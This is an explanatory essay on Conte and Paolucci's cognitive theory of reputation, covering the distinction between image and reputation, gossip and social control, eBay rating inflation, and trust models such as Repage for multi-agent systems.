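# Conte and Paolucci's theory of reputation and its use in computational trust models

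## Why agents need to judge one another, and where the theory came from

Conte and Paolucci's theory of reputation explains how judgements about people, firms and computer programs spread through a group, and how its members use them. Rosaria Conte, a cognitive and social scientist, and Mario Paolucci, who trained as a physicist, developed it in Rome from the late 1990s. They distinguish image, what someone personally believes about another, from reputation, what someone believes the group is saying about the other, whether or not it is true. Social scientists have used the theory to simulate how groups keep order. Computer scientists have built it into programs that have to choose whom to deal with.

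### Agents and the choice of a partner

An agent, in this literature, is anything that acts on its own account. ISTC-CNR's *theory and technology of reputation* (2009), a booklet for general readers from the Rome institute, counts persons, companies and institutions as agents, along with programs capable of limited autonomous action. Agents in this theory also have goals, form beliefs and choose their actions based on both. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that share an environment and affect one another, each making its own choices. Examples include the buyers and sellers in an online auction, and programs that bid against each other for disk space or processor time.

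People need partners for many of their goals, but some partners cheat, so they face the problem of partner selection. In a small settlement, people can partly solve it because they meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved. Giardini, Conte and Paolucci (2017), in *Reputation for Complex Societies*, argue that the difficulty arises when groups outgrow this, and a person often deals with a stranger they may never see again. Following the psychologists Chris and Uta Frith, they list three ways to learn about a stranger: deal with them, watch them deal with others, or hear about them. Dealing with them is the most reliable way but also the riskiest, since a buyer who learns first-hand that a seller cheats has already lost the money. Watching requires being present. Hearsay takes almost no effort to obtain, but the speaker may be mistaken or lying.

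George Akerlof gave economists their standard account of what happens when this information does not spread. In 1970 he described a used-car market in which sellers know their cars' defects and buyers cannot detect them. Buyers will not pay full price for a car that may be bad, so owners of good cars withdraw and the bad cars, the "lemons", remain. Giardini and colleagues find the same problem among the Maghribi traders of the eleventh-century Mediterranean and on auction sites, where the buyer learns the quality of the goods only after paying.

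### What a computational trust model does

A computational trust model is a procedure that a program uses to estimate how far it can rely on another agent. The procedure draws on the outcomes of the program's own past dealings and, in many models, on reports from other agents. The estimate is usually a number, and it often applies to the agent in a particular role, such as seller. The program uses it to decide whether to accept an offer, or which of several offers to choose.

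Stephen Marsh's work in the early 1990s set the pattern for later trust models. An agent weighs a potential partner's record against what it stands to gain and how much the transaction matters, and goes ahead if the result exceeds a threshold. It then updates the record with the outcome. Later designers also let agents use third-party reports, so they had to decide how much weight to give a stranger's report about another stranger. New models appeared faster than ways to compare them. According to CORDIS's *Final Activity Report Summary* on SOCIALREP, a European research project, no common environment for testing the models under equal conditions existed until the project built one, a game in which agents using different models compete.

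Giardini and colleagues complain that designers in this field treat trust and reputation as the same thing. This complaint stems from two older bodies of work, one in evolutionary biology and one in online commerce, which Conte and Paolucci set out to answer.

### Indirect reciprocity and the donation game

Biologists have long asked why anyone helps a person who will never return the favour. One explanation, which the biologist Richard Alexander called indirect reciprocity, is that third parties help those known to have helped others. Nowak and Sigmund (1998) modelled this idea in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, and their model became the usual reference point.

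Nowak and Sigmund's model is based on the donation game. Two players are picked at random, one as donor and one as recipient. The donor can give the recipient a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c* to itself, or refuse, in which case neither gets anything. A donor always does better in a single encounter by refusing, but a population of helpers does better than a population of refusers. Each player has an image score that starts at zero, rises by one when the player helps as a donor, and falls by one when the player refuses. A player's strategy is a threshold *k*, and the player helps only recipients whose score is at least *k*. A player with a very low *k* helps everybody, one with a very high *k* helps nobody, and one with *k* = 0 helps newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused.

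In one simulation they ran 100 players through 125 encounters per generation. Help was worth ten times as much to the recipient as the helper gave up, and players left offspring in proportion to their winnings. After 166 generations, only players with *k* = 0 were left. Cooperation was less stable when they allowed mutations. Unconditional helpers then spread, since nothing selects against them in a population that is already cooperating. Defectors exploited these helpers until discriminating players drove the defectors out, and the cycle repeated endlessly.

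All of this assumed that everyone knew everyone else's score. In a second version, only the recipient and, on average, ten randomly chosen onlookers learned what a donor had done, so each player had their own incomplete list of scores. Cooperation then fell sharply as groups grew, with cooperative strategies making up 90% of the population over time in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

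A simpler version, with only discriminators and defectors, gives a condition for cooperation to last. Let *q* be the probability that a donor knows the recipient's score, and suppose that donors who do not know it help anyway. Among discriminators, over many rounds, a helper loses *c* for each turn as donor and gains *b* for each turn as recipient. A defector loses nothing and gains *b* only from donors who do not know its score, a fraction 1 − *q* of them. Helping is better when *b* − *c* > (1 − *q*)*b*, which simplifies to *q* > *c*/*b*. If *b* is ten times *c*, donors must know the score more than one time in ten.

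Conte and Paolucci object that players in these models perceive scores directly. Players do not tell one another about scores, so they never have to decide whether to believe or repeat a report. Sabater, Paolucci and Conte (2006), in *Repage*, class the score as image and say that evolutionary game theorists overlooked reputation altogether, including the choice to report an evaluation that one does not share. In a review of Conte and Paolucci's book *Reputation in Artificial Societies*, the sociologist Flaminio Squazzoni describes the change they wanted as a move from the "reputed agent" to the "reputing agent", from the person who has the reputation to the people who give it.

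This criticism describes the model fairly but is a little hard on Nowak and Sigmund, who wrote that players can also learn about each other by talking and that language must have made indirect reciprocity easier. They simplified drastically on purpose, to study the basic mechanism. Their result on group size is also a good reason to study talk, because ten onlookers are too few for a group of 100, and gossip is the obvious way to raise *q*, the probability of knowing another player's score. But a single probability cannot represent talk that is partly false, or speakers who pass on things they do not believe.

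### Ratings computed by a website

Online markets such as eBay instead collect feedback from the parties to each sale, combine it into a score and show that score to everyone. Giardini and colleagues call the result "centralized image". Participants report to a central authority and don't share their evaluations with one another. The authority combines these individual judgments but keeps no record of what people are saying about a seller.

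Giardini and colleagues cite research in which a seller's rating slightly raised the price buyers would pay, and other work in which reputation improved the quality of goods. They also judge such rating systems only moderately efficient, partly because the feedback is so heavily positive. Sabater and colleagues saw more promise in multi-agent trust models, where each agent can keep its own view of the others. But they thought designers had mostly been improving existing market tools, when they should first have worked out how reputation works in human societies.

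### The Rome group and its partners

Conte studied philosophy at La Sapienza in Rome, according to the memorial notice by IFAAMAS, a foundation for research on multi-agent systems. She founded and led the Laboratory of Agent Based Social Simulation (LABSS), part of the Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies of Italy's National Research Council (ISTC-CNR). Her page at the laboratory lists her interests as cooperation, altruism, social norms and how reputation regulates conduct. She also helped launch European research in social simulation, which studies societies using populations of simple programs. She died on 5 July 2016.

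Paolucci took a degree in physics and then worked with Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi for his doctorate, according to IRPPS's *Mario Paolucci*. He began his career at the same Rome institute and since July 2020 has directed another, the Institute for Research on Population and Social Policies. Castelfranchi and Maria Miceli had analysed evaluation as the belief that something is good or bad for some goal, and Conte and Paolucci built on that analysis. They use "social evaluation" to mean a judgement of how good or bad an agent is with respect to a goal, a norm, a standard or a skill.

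In an early paper, Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998) simulated a population in which some agents obeyed a norm and others cheated. Without gossip, the obedient agents never did as well as the cheats. Conte and Paolucci (2002) set out the full theory in *Reputation in Artificial Societies*, published that October, which distinguishes image from reputation and uses simulations to study the effects of each. The opening chapter, *Social Order* (2002), quotes Thomas Hobbes on men who want the same thing, cannot share it, and fight over it. Conte and Paolucci present reputation as part of a less violent alternative. An agent acquires a reputation when others pass along beliefs about how people rate its conduct, where good conduct may mean cooperating, helping, returning favours or obeying a norm.

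Squazzoni recommended the book warmly but had two doubts about it. First, the simulations were highly abstract and did not represent any particular society, and comparing one simulated setting with another could not validate them. He wanted experiments with human subjects. Second, he thought Conte and Paolucci moved too easily between human societies and engineered ones. The designer of an online community knows what it is for, whereas people in a society disagree about what counts as good conduct, and a group that follows its own norms faithfully may be doing wrong. He gave the example of Enron and asked whether the person who broke ranks there was a cheater.

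Conte and Paolucci's next partner was Jordi Sabater-Mir, a computer scientist at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona who had already built his own trust model. In 2006 the three presented Repage, a program that stores image and reputation separately inside an agent. From April 2006 their two institutes also worked together in eRep, a three-year European project that Paolucci coordinated, with the universities of Groningen and Bayreuth as the other members. eRep's *Publishable Final Activity Report* (2009) lists laboratory experiments and software among the project's results. Conte, Paolucci and Sabater-Mir (2008) summarised the work in *Reputation for innovating social networks* and described the theory as the product of a decade's work.

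### The paradox of sociality

The 2006 paper on Repage opens with the problem that the distinction between image and reputation is supposed to solve. Sabater and colleagues call it the paradox of sociality, the trade-off between an agent's autonomy and its need to adapt to the agents around it. An autonomous agent picks its partners by its own evaluations. But first-hand experience is slow and takes a lot of effort, so the agent also needs other agents' evaluations. If it adopts whatever it hears and repeats it as its own opinion, it no longer judges for itself.

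An agent can partly resolve this paradox by discounting each report according to how reliable its source has been, as many trust models do. This settles what the agent should believe but not what it should pass on, which Sabater and colleagues see as the real difficulty. They argue that if agents transmit only the evaluations they have come to believe, the circulation of social knowledge "is bound to stop soon".

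Their solution is to let an agent record what others say without having to accept it. The agent can believe that people call a certain seller dishonest and leave open whether the seller is dishonest. It then decides separately whether to believe the evaluation and whether to repeat it, so it can take part in the group's talk while keeping its own view. Sabater and colleagues concede that this makes the agent complicated, since it may hold contradictory evaluations of the same target and must work out what to do about them. They think real minds are complicated in the same way.

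Giardini and colleagues illustrate reputation with a dentist called John, who people say is very good. Suppose instead that Anna, who has been John's patient for six years and likes him, keeps hearing at work that he is a bad dentist. None of the colleagues who say this has ever been his patient, and when she asks where they heard it, they answer that everybody knows. Then Ben, who is new in town and has a toothache, asks her whom he should see. Anna can keep her own next appointment with John and still truthfully tell Ben that John has a bad reputation. Sabater and colleagues give almost the same example: "I like that guy, but others say he is a cheater". If Anna had kept only a single score for John that combined her experience with the office talk, she could report neither her own opinion nor his reputation. Ben has no experience of John to weigh against what she tells him. If he books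 with someone else, John loses a patient because Anna repeated a claim she didn't believe.

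## What image and reputation are

Suppose Anna has an opinion of John, a dentist, and a belief about what people say of him. Conte and Paolucci build both from what Miceli and Castelfranchi call an evaluative belief, the belief that something is good or bad for some goal.

### From evaluation to image

Believing that something can help achieve a goal is a way of evaluating it, as when someone who wants to open a parcel thinks a kitchen knife will do it. The evaluation is social when the means to the goal is another agent. For example, Anna wants healthy teeth and believes that John, a dentist, can keep them healthy. Giardini and colleagues add that only a social evaluation can concern willingness as well as capacity. A skilled dentist may still rush his work or recommend unnecessary fillings.

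The goal may belong to someone other than the evaluator. For example, a father choosing a dentist for his small daughter judges the candidates by her interests, which she may not be aware of.

An image is a social evaluation that its holder believes. It concerns the target in a particular role or for a particular purpose. For example, *Reputation-based decisions for logic-based cognitive agents* (Pinyol, Sabater-Mir and colleagues, 2012) describes a man whom someone rates very highly for obtaining two boxes of good wine. This rating implies nothing about how well he drives. An image also has an owner, the person who is judging. ISTC-CNR's booklet gives the example "I believe John is a good guy", where "I" identifies the owner.

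### Shared evaluation, shared voice and reputation

Anna also keeps track of what other people think and say, and Sabater and colleagues distinguish three beliefs she can form about it. If her colleagues Carla, Dario and Elena each tell her "I think John is a bad dentist", she forms a shared evaluation, which is a belief about what people she can name think. If they each tell her "people say John is a bad dentist", she forms a shared voice, which is a belief that all three have heard the same talk, and she learns nothing about their own opinions. After months of such remarks from these three and from people she hardly knows, she concludes that most people in town would confirm that the talk exists, although she could not list them. This conclusion is the third belief, and the only one of the three that is about John's reputation.

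Sabater and colleagues define these beliefs in words. To write them in symbols, let Bel(Anna, *p*) mean that Anna believes *p*. Let *good* stand for "John is a good dentist", *bad* for "John is a bad dentist", and *talk* for "people say that John is a bad dentist".

| Type of belief | What Anna believes | In symbols | Whom she can name as the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | John is a good dentist | Bel(Anna, *good*) | Herself |
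| Shared evaluation | Carla, Dario and Elena each think John is a bad dentist | Bel(Anna, Bel(Carla, *bad*) and Bel(Dario, *bad*) and Bel(Elena, *bad*)) | All three evaluators |
| Shared voice | Carla, Dario and Elena would each confirm that people call John a bad dentist | Bel(Anna, Bel(Carla, *talk*) and Bel(Dario, *talk*) and Bel(Elena, *talk*)) | The three who report the talk, but not the people they heard it from |
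| Reputation | Most people in town would confirm that people call John a bad dentist | Bel(Anna, for most *x* in town, Bel(*x*, *talk*)) | Nobody, only the group |

All of these except image are meta-beliefs, which are beliefs about what others believe or say. Anna can therefore hold all four beliefs in the table at once without contradicting herself.

The four beliefs are also true or false under different conditions. If John is an excellent dentist, Anna's image of him is correct. Her belief that he has a bad reputation may also be correct, since it concerns what people in town say about him. According to Quattrociocchi and Conte's *Exploiting Reputation in Distributed Virtual Environments* (2011), a belief about reputation is true when the evaluation really is widespread, whether or not the evaluation is accurate. Anna would be wrong about John's reputation if the talk were confined to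 her office.

Sabater and colleagues call a shared evaluation "essentially a special case of an image". This is surprising, because a shared evaluation contains one belief inside another, and because Anna's conflicts with her own image of John. Their reason seems to be that identifiable people hold the evaluation, and a listener who considers them good sources is likely to adopt it. So nesting alone does not distinguish reputation from image. A belief about reputation must also concern what people say instead of what they think, and it must no longer depend on particular speakers, a change Sabater and colleagues call "loss of reference".

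If Anna can name her sources, she can judge how far to rely on them. She can ask Carla whether she has ever been John's patient. She can discount Dario, who was wrong about the last two plumbers he warned her against, and she may find out that all three are relying on Elena's brother-in-law. She can do none of this if her only source is "everybody knows". Quattrociocchi and Conte point out that an evaluation that spreads in this way loses the record of who made it, when and on what grounds, and that people pass it on without checking it. They criticise other trust models for leaving an agent unable to tell a rumour from an opinion that several known agents share.

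The theory is vaguer about how Anna infers a reputation from a shared voice. A reputation requires "most members" of a group to agree that the talk exists, but she cannot survey the town, and Sabater and colleagues don't say how many voices would justify the generalisation. They also assume in their program that an agent never confuses one type of information with another. But a person who heard a rumour from a single bitter ex-patient can forget the source and remember the rumour as common knowledge.

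### Evaluators, targets, beneficiaries and third parties

An image involves three sets of agents: evaluators, the targets they judge, and the beneficiaries whose interests the judgement serves. Reputation adds third parties, who know that the evaluation circulates and can pass it on. Conte and Paolucci also call them memetic agents, after the idea that beliefs spread by copying, or gossipers if they do pass the evaluation on. Quattrociocchi and Conte find all four roles in the sentence "Silvio is considered an honest person". The evaluators think Silvio, the target, is honest. The beneficiaries are the people to whom his honesty matters, and the third parties repeat that he is considered honest, whether or not they think so themselves.

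One agent can play several roles. Under a norm such as the ban on murder, everyone is an evaluator, a target and a beneficiary. Giardini and colleagues separate the roles with the example of children's television. The children who watch in the afternoon are the beneficiaries, the adults who look after them are the evaluators, and the writers and the station staff who choose the programmes are the targets. The roles can still overlap, because the adults may have adopted the children's interest as their own, and a scriptwriter may have children at home. If the target is the broadcasting company itself, it does not overlap with the evaluators, because a company cannot be a parent. A childless commuter who has heard that the afternoon programmes are bad and mentions it to a colleague is only a third party.

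Evaluators are usually third parties as well, because they tend to know that other people talk about the evaluation they hold. But a third party need not be an evaluator. Anna, for example, is a third party to the evaluation "John is a bad dentist" but not one of its evaluators.

According to Giardini and colleagues, a target, unlike a beneficiary, should be able to make decisions, because others hold it responsible for harm it could have prevented. Firms and institutions can therefore be targets. The target is always explicit, but speakers often leave out the beneficiary. People who call someone honest, for example, rarely say who benefits from that honesty, and the beneficiary may be society as a whole. Others can also promote a beneficiary's interests, as when members of a majority support norms that protect a minority.

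Pinyol and colleagues define beneficiaries differently, as the agents who use an evaluation. Their example is eBay, where some buyers rate a seller and other buyers read the ratings. This definition excludes the children in the television example, because a four-year-old does not consult anyone's opinion of the broadcaster. The 2017 definition suits the theory better, since an evaluation always refers to a goal and someone must have that goal. Both definitions often pick out the same person. For example, Ben needs a good dentist, and he also uses what Anna tells him.

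### Reputation as a social artifact

Conte and Paolucci call reputation a social artifact, something that people produce together. In *Reputation*, they treat it as both a property of agents and the process by which people transmit beliefs about that property. Giardini and colleagues describe how the process produces the property. An evaluation starts in somebody's mind and spreads through a group as talk, and those who hear it form their own beliefs about it. The target then has a new property: John is now a dentist with a bad name, whatever Anna thinks of him and whether or not he has heard about it. The property is emergent because it arises from many conversations and no single speaker can confer it.

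Giardini and colleagues compare this property to the scarlet letter that the heroine of Nathaniel Hawthorne's novel has to wear on her clothes. They consider reputation more powerful than the letter because people may not perceive their own reputation, which makes it harder to control. John, for example, may notice only that fewer new patients are calling.

Targets do have some influence over their reputations. *Reputation and morality* describes a causal chain in which a stubborn person acts stubbornly, others notice and talk about it, and the person gets a reputation for being stubborn. Someone who wants to avoid that reputation can break the chain early by acting less stubbornly. This remedy is weaker for John. Treating his present patients well improves their images of him, but the people who spread the rumour have no contact with his work.

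In *Social Spaces and Field Boundaries in Reputation Formation*, Giardini and Squazzoni (2022) cite cases in which conduct explains reputation even less. Students rate female university teachers lower than male ones, even on how many days they take to return graded papers, which can be counted. When Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had cheated on emissions tests, the reputation of the whole German car industry suffered too. According to Squazzoni's review of their 2002 book, Conte and Paolucci call this last effect the contagion of reputation, or prejudice, in which people extend one agent's reputation to others they put in the same class. They simulated only how a reputation passes from speaker to speaker and left contagion for later work.

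The Rome group uses the word "artifact" to emphasise purpose more than deliberate design. An artifact is usually something that somebody made for a purpose, such as a hammer or eBay's rating system, but nobody designed gossip. ISTC-CNR's booklet describes reputation as "evolved precisely to achieve social order in the absence of a central authority". Di Tosto's doctoral thesis, *Cooperation Through Communication* (2009), likewise calls it a complex artefact whose ultimate function is to enforce norms without a central institution.

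Something can have a function without a designer, as the heart does, if it exists because of what it does. The evidence that this is true of reputation is thin. Sabater and colleagues write only that reputation "probably" evolved together with language, and Paolucci and Conte present their ideas about its role in the evolution of altruism as speculation. Gossip also serves private ends, and Giardini and colleagues themselves cite work on people who use it to advertise their own achievements or to damage others. Another difficulty is that, according to Squazzoni, online communities are "engineered social artifacts" with an identifiable goal, while real societies have no identifiable goal.

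Reputation is still a social artifact in a weaker sense. Walkers who cross a field by the same route wear a path into it without meaning to, and the path grows over when they stop coming. People make and maintain a reputation in much the same way, by talking. The definitions of image and reputation need only this weaker sense, and they would stand even if gossip turned out to do societies more harm than good. The stronger claim also doesn't help to tell the two apart, since the booklet calls image a social artifact as well.

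### Where the definitions disagree

In a 2017 chapter, Giardini and colleagues explain reputation in a way that conflicts with the 2006 paper on Repage. They list three components: a believed evaluation of an agent, an evaluation that spreads through a population, and a property of the agent. In their example, John has a very good reputation, which means that someone believes he is good at his job, an indefinite number of people share that belief, and he actually has some skill.

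The three components make better sense as a description of the ordinary case, in which a skilled dentist impresses his patients and they tell others, than as conditions for having a reputation. As conditions, they would exclude the cases the theory was meant to explain. Anna's John may be an excellent dentist with a bad reputation, which would be impossible if a reputation had to have some real basis. Requiring shared belief would also rule out a reputation that most people repeat and few accept, yet the same chapter says that a third party need not believe the evaluation and may even think it false.

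The 2017 chapter also phrases the meta-belief as "I believe that others believe that he is a good dentist", whereas Sabater and colleagues referred in 2006 to an evaluation that people communicate. The two wordings give different answers in an office where everyone repeats that John is a bad dentist but nobody believes it. If Anna knows that nobody believes it, she would have to deny on the 2017 wording that he has a bad reputation there, though he has one on the 2006 wording. The theory needs the 2006 wording, because Sabater and colleagues claim that meta-beliefs can spread through a population while the beliefs inside them do not. The brackets in Paolucci and Conte's definition of reputation as socially transmitted "(meta-) beliefs" leave the matter open.

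Under the 2006 wording, a reputation does not have to begin with somebody's opinion. Suppose a rival dentist tells ten people "they say John is careless" when nobody has said so. The statement is false at first, but if the ten repeat it to their friends and the friends repeat it too, it becomes true that people say so, though no one ever judged John's work. Squazzoni summarises the book as treating image as the input of transmission and reputation as the output. That is the usual order of events, but the dentist's rumour starts without an image. Pinyol and colleagues require at least one evaluator behind every reputation, which would exclude this rumour unless "evaluators" can also mean people whom the gossipers merely suppose to exist.

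Sources also disagree about what image is based on. Giardini and colleagues write in 2017 that it rests on direct experience or observation. According to ISTC-CNR's booklet, an agent can form an image from direct experience, communications it trusts, or both, and the distinction between image and reputation should not be confused with the familiar one between experience and hearsay. For example, someone can firmly believe that a company keeps its contracts without having dealt with it, or can present their own bad experience as a rumour to hide their involvement.

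The booklet's wider definition, in which an image need not come from direct experience, is necessary for the theory to cover hearsay that an agent has accepted. For example, Ben has never met John, but Anna tells him that she has been John's patient for six years and thinks highly of him. If Ben believes her, he now has his own belief about how good John is. That belief is not about what people say, so it can only be an image. Repage also uses the wider definition. According to Pinyol and colleagues, it computes an agent's image of a seller from the agent's own purchases and the images that other agents report.

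People probably still use the narrower definition because direct experience is the easiest example of an image and experimenters need something to show people. In a laboratory auction for the eRep project, ISTC-CNR and its partners gave bidders several scores for each seller. They classed eBay-style feedback and the experiences of friends as image-based information, since both summarised what particular people had experienced. Their reputation-based score came from an invented website that collected evaluations without revealing who had made them. This is a reasonable way to present the two kinds of information, but a bidder who believed the reputation-based score would then have an image of the seller.

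### Criticism of the distinction

Squazzoni treated the difference between image and reputation as the core of the 2002 book and did not dispute it, but one of his objections is relevant to the definitions. Every social evaluation measures its target against a goal or a norm, and in his Enron example the person who broke ranks could have been a traitor to colleagues and a hero to the public. The definition of reputation allows for this, because a reputation exists within a group and one person can have two, but it does not explain how either group acquired its norm. Conte and Paolucci's simulations had started with a norm already in place, and Squazzoni asked them to study how reputation helps norms emerge.

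Even some people close to the theory have defined reputation differently. In 2022 Francesca Giardini, who wrote the 2017 chapter with Conte and Paolucci, and Squazzoni defined it as "an evaluative belief, an opinion grounded in personal experience or in information from others", which is image in the terms of the 2002 book. They were introducing a set of sociology articles to a wide readership and did not argue against the older distinction. They also kept part of it, insisting that reputation results from how people evaluate and communicate and may be independent of what the target did. But under their definition, Anna's belief that people call John a bad dentist would not count as a belief about his reputation, because it is not her opinion of him.

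The philosopher Andrés Páez sets a more demanding test in *Reputation and Group Dispositions* (2018), which asks when a person, product or company really has the reputation that someone attributes to it, deserved or not. He requires that the information has spread through the group in a certain way, and that most members are disposed to interpret and evaluate the target in a way shaped by it. Conte and Paolucci have no requirement like the second. In the office where everyone repeats the rumour about John but nobody believes it, he has a bad reputation by their definition. If his colleagues would still judge his work on its merits, he does not have one by Páez's.

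A defender of Conte and Paolucci can reply that Páez has built an effect of reputation into its definition. Conte and Paolucci separate recognising that an evaluation is circulating from deciding whether to believe it and how to act. A researcher who keeps these apart can observe whether a rumour changes anyone's judgement, whereas on Páez's definition a rumour that changes nobody's judgement is not a reputation.

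But Páez also describes how someone's reputation can influence the image others form of them, which is easy to overlook when the two are treated separately. People who have heard about someone's reputation form expectations and often look for behaviour that confirms them, which distorts their evaluation. Anna, who has heard for months that John is a bad dentist, may notice a twinge at her next appointment that she would have ignored a year ago. If she then thinks less of him, she will attribute it to her own experience.

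## Why agents repeat evaluations they may not believe

Anna tells Ben that people call John a bad dentist, although she doubts that he is one. Conte and Paolucci need to explain why people repeat evaluations they doubt, because if only believers repeated an evaluation, it would spread no further than the belief itself.

### Three decisions about the same target

Pinyol's *Reputation-Based Decisions for Cognitive Agents* defines the three kinds of decision that the theory separates. Epistemic decisions are about forming and updating social evaluations, including whether to accept what one hears. Pragmatic-strategic decisions are about how to behave towards possible partners based on those evaluations. Memetic decisions are about how and when to spread the evaluations.

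Anna does not believe the rumour about John and keeps her appointment with him, but she still repeats it to Ben. Her neighbour Franco might think that John is a bad dentist, book with him only because no other dentist is available this week, and tell nobody because John is his landlord's brother. Ben may have no opinion, but go to another dentist to be safe and mention the rumour to a friend. Knowing what these people believe about John would not be enough to predict what they do or say.

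According to Pinyol, designers of trust models have worked mostly on epistemic decisions and handled the other two kinds ad hoc. The theory of transmission is mainly about memetic decisions.

### What a speaker answers for

Sabater and colleagues base their explanation on what a speaker commits to. If Anna tells Ben "John is a bad dentist" and Ben later finds that John is excellent, he can complain that she misled him. If she tells him "people say John is a bad dentist", her statement is true as long as people do say it, so she can make it sincerely without sharing the opinion. Giardini and colleagues add that because reputation is impersonal, spreading it can carry less responsibility than spreading an image.

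Wording an evaluation as hearsay can make it worth passing on when asserting it plainly would not be. Let *g* be what the speaker gains by passing it on, *R* the harm she suffers if someone she has misled or offended retaliates, and *f* the probability of retaliation after a plain assertion. Let *h* be the fraction of the expected harm *fR* that remains when she words the evaluation as hearsay, with *h* = 1 for a plain assertion. She speaks if *g* > *hfR*. If *g* = 1, *R* = 20 and *f* = 0.1, the expected harm from a plain assertion is 2, so she keeps quiet. She speaks if hearsay cuts that harm by more than half. In Sabater and colleagues' argument, *h* is close to zero, so almost any gain is enough.

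Agents may benefit socially from repeating evaluations. Giardini and colleagues suggest that people who pass on others' reputations seem like members of the group, and so earn a good name without the usual sacrifices.

If this is right, evaluations should circulate more widely, especially bad ones about people who can retaliate. A reputation can also spread even when most people think it is undeserved. Liars should prefer rumour to assertion, and Sabater and colleagues advise anyone who wants to deceive others about a person's reputation to report it as a rumour, even one that contradicts their own opinion. Someone who says "I don't believe it myself, but they say John drinks" sounds fair to John. Evidence that John is sober does not prove her wrong, because her lie is that people say he drinks, which is much harder to check.

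*Gossip for social control in natural and artificial societies* (Giardini and Conte, 2012) builds on the fact that talking takes little effort. A person who punishes a cheat bears the burden alone while the whole group benefits, so everyone would rather leave it to someone else. This is the problem of second-order cooperation. Giardini and Conte argue from ethnographic studies and simulations that gossip makes social control less burdensome without making it less effective. Giardini and Paolucci (2017) restate the argument in an article dedicated to Conte and speculate about why people find gossip attractive.

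Gossip carries little risk partly because gossipers are hard to hold responsible, but this also makes it less risky to accuse someone falsely. If too many accusations were false, the group would isolate honest people, and gossip would no longer work as social control. The argument holds only if hearsay protects speakers enough that they talk, but not so much that they can say anything.

### Two believers among ten

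Suppose two of the ten people in an office believe that John is a bad dentist, and each person who speaks about it tells one colleague who has not yet heard. If only believers speak, and they fail to convince the two people they tell, only four of the ten will know of the evaluation. If those who hear it repeat it as something people say, without believing it themselves, two more colleagues hear it in each round, and all ten know after four rounds. Once the last two tell friends outside the office, eight people have repeated an evaluation that they do not believe.

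A newcomer picks three of the ten at random and asks whether people call John a bad dentist. All three say yes. If she had asked whether they themselves thought so, the chance of two saying yes would have been about 7%, since only 8 of the 120 possible trios include both believers. If she counts all ten confirmations of the rumour as personal opinions of John, she overestimates the number of critics fivefold. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a 2021 review, describes evidence that people give gossip more credit when it comes from several independent sources. The newcomer's sources are not independent, but she can't tell that from hearing what "people say".

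The example assumes that the believers convince nobody. More generally, suppose each speaker tells *m* people and a fraction *p* of them repeat the evaluation. Each speaker then produces *mp* new speakers, and the talk grows if *mp* is above 1, at least until most people have heard it. When *m* is 2 and a quarter of hearers believe the evaluation, it dies out if only believers repeat it (*mp* = 0.5), but it spreads if three quarters of hearers are willing to repeat it (*mp* = 1.5). If 70% of hearers believed it, believers alone would keep it going (*mp* = 1.4). Sabater and colleagues' prediction that circulation stops when agents transmit only what they believe therefore holds only if hearers are sceptical enough to keep *mp* below 1.

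### Courtesy on eBay

A buyer who rated a seller on eBay in its early years was in almost the opposite position to someone spreading a rumour. The buyer's name was on the rating, the rating described the buyer's own purchase, and the seller could respond by rating the buyer badly. In the inequality, *h* was 1 and *g* was close to zero, because a rating mostly helps other buyers. One would expect such buyers to leave no rating or a favourable one. Giardini and colleagues report both problems in online markets and call them under-provision and overscoring.

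Conte and Paolucci (2003), in *Social Cognitive Factors of Unfair Ratings in Reputation Reporting Systems*, saw traders' mostly positive feedback as a "courtesy equilibrium", in which traders cooperate by returning praise and nobody wants to be the first to complain. The main evidence at the time came from Resnick and Zeckhauser's (2002) *Trust among Strangers*, which analysed all eBay transactions from February to June 1999. Traders left feedback more than half the time, even though they weren't paid to, and it was almost always positive.

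The economists Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu described how such a market could sustain itself. As Sabater and colleagues summarise their argument, a seller's first negative ratings lower the price of the seller's goods until the seller leaves, perhaps to return under another name. Other sellers build a good record as buyers before they start selling. Once a seller has a long record of praise, a complaint hardly changes it, so even a good seller may be tempted to sell a defective item as a sound one. Chrysanthos Dellarocas proposed deleting every rating except the latest, so that each sale would affect the seller's record.

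eBay changed its own rules in May 2007. According to Klein and colleagues, who studied the site's feedback mechanism, buyers could now add anonymous ratings of a seller on four criteria. This is what one would do if fear of retaliation was the problem. But it cannot be the whole problem. Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis found in 2015 that eBay buyers complained far more often than they left negative ratings, even when sellers could not directly retaliate. On Airbnb, Andrey Fradkin and colleagues found that 20% of guests who privately said they would not recommend a host still gave a favourable public rating. *Inflated reputations* points to leniency under uncertainty as another cause. A buyer whose parcel arrives late, for instance, may not know whether to blame the seller or the post. In simulations last updated in November 2025, Slee, in *Lake Wobegon and the Panopticon*, gives a role to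 social exchange between the two parties. That is closer to courtesy in the everyday sense than to fear.

Inflated ratings can still be useful. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023) fitted a model of rating behaviour to eBay data and found that 25 transactions were enough to identify a seller's type correctly more than 95% of the time. For example, if good sellers receive one negative rating in a hundred and bad sellers one in ten, nearly all ratings are positive, but a single negative rating multiplies the odds that the seller is bad by ten. Conte and Paolucci were right that courtesy distorts the scores, but it is less clear that this stops buyers from learning much from them. However, the model assumes that seller types are fixed, so it does not show whether an established seller will stay honest.

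### Whether hearsay protects the speaker

If the commitment argument is right, people should blame a speaker less for a false statement if the speaker presented it as hearsay. Mahr and Csibra (2021), in *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability*, gave 427 people short stories in which two speakers made conflicting statements, such as two brothers reporting different scores for a basketball game. Each speaker said "I saw that", said "somebody told me that" or gave no source. On scales from 1 to 6, participants rated how much they believed each speaker and then, after learning that both were wrong, how much they blamed each for misleading them. Saying "somebody told me that" reduced blame by about 1.5 points and belief by about 1.7 points, compared with a plain statement.

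Linguists disagree about whether "I heard" removes a speaker's commitment completely, reduces it or leaves it intact. In *The Effect of Hearsay on Speaker Commitment*, Yates, van Tiel and colleagues (2026) measured activity in the muscle used to frown while 57 Dutch speakers read about someone who said that Jack was a bachelor and then added that he was married. Activity rose to 134% of its resting level when the first claim was a plain assertion, to about 128% when it began with "I heard", and to 111% when the speaker did not contradict themselves. About three quarters of the extra frowning therefore remained when the claim was hearsay. This number should be treated with caution, since frowning at a contradiction is different from blaming a gossip. But the result counts against the strict version of the argument, in which the speaker vouches only for having heard something.

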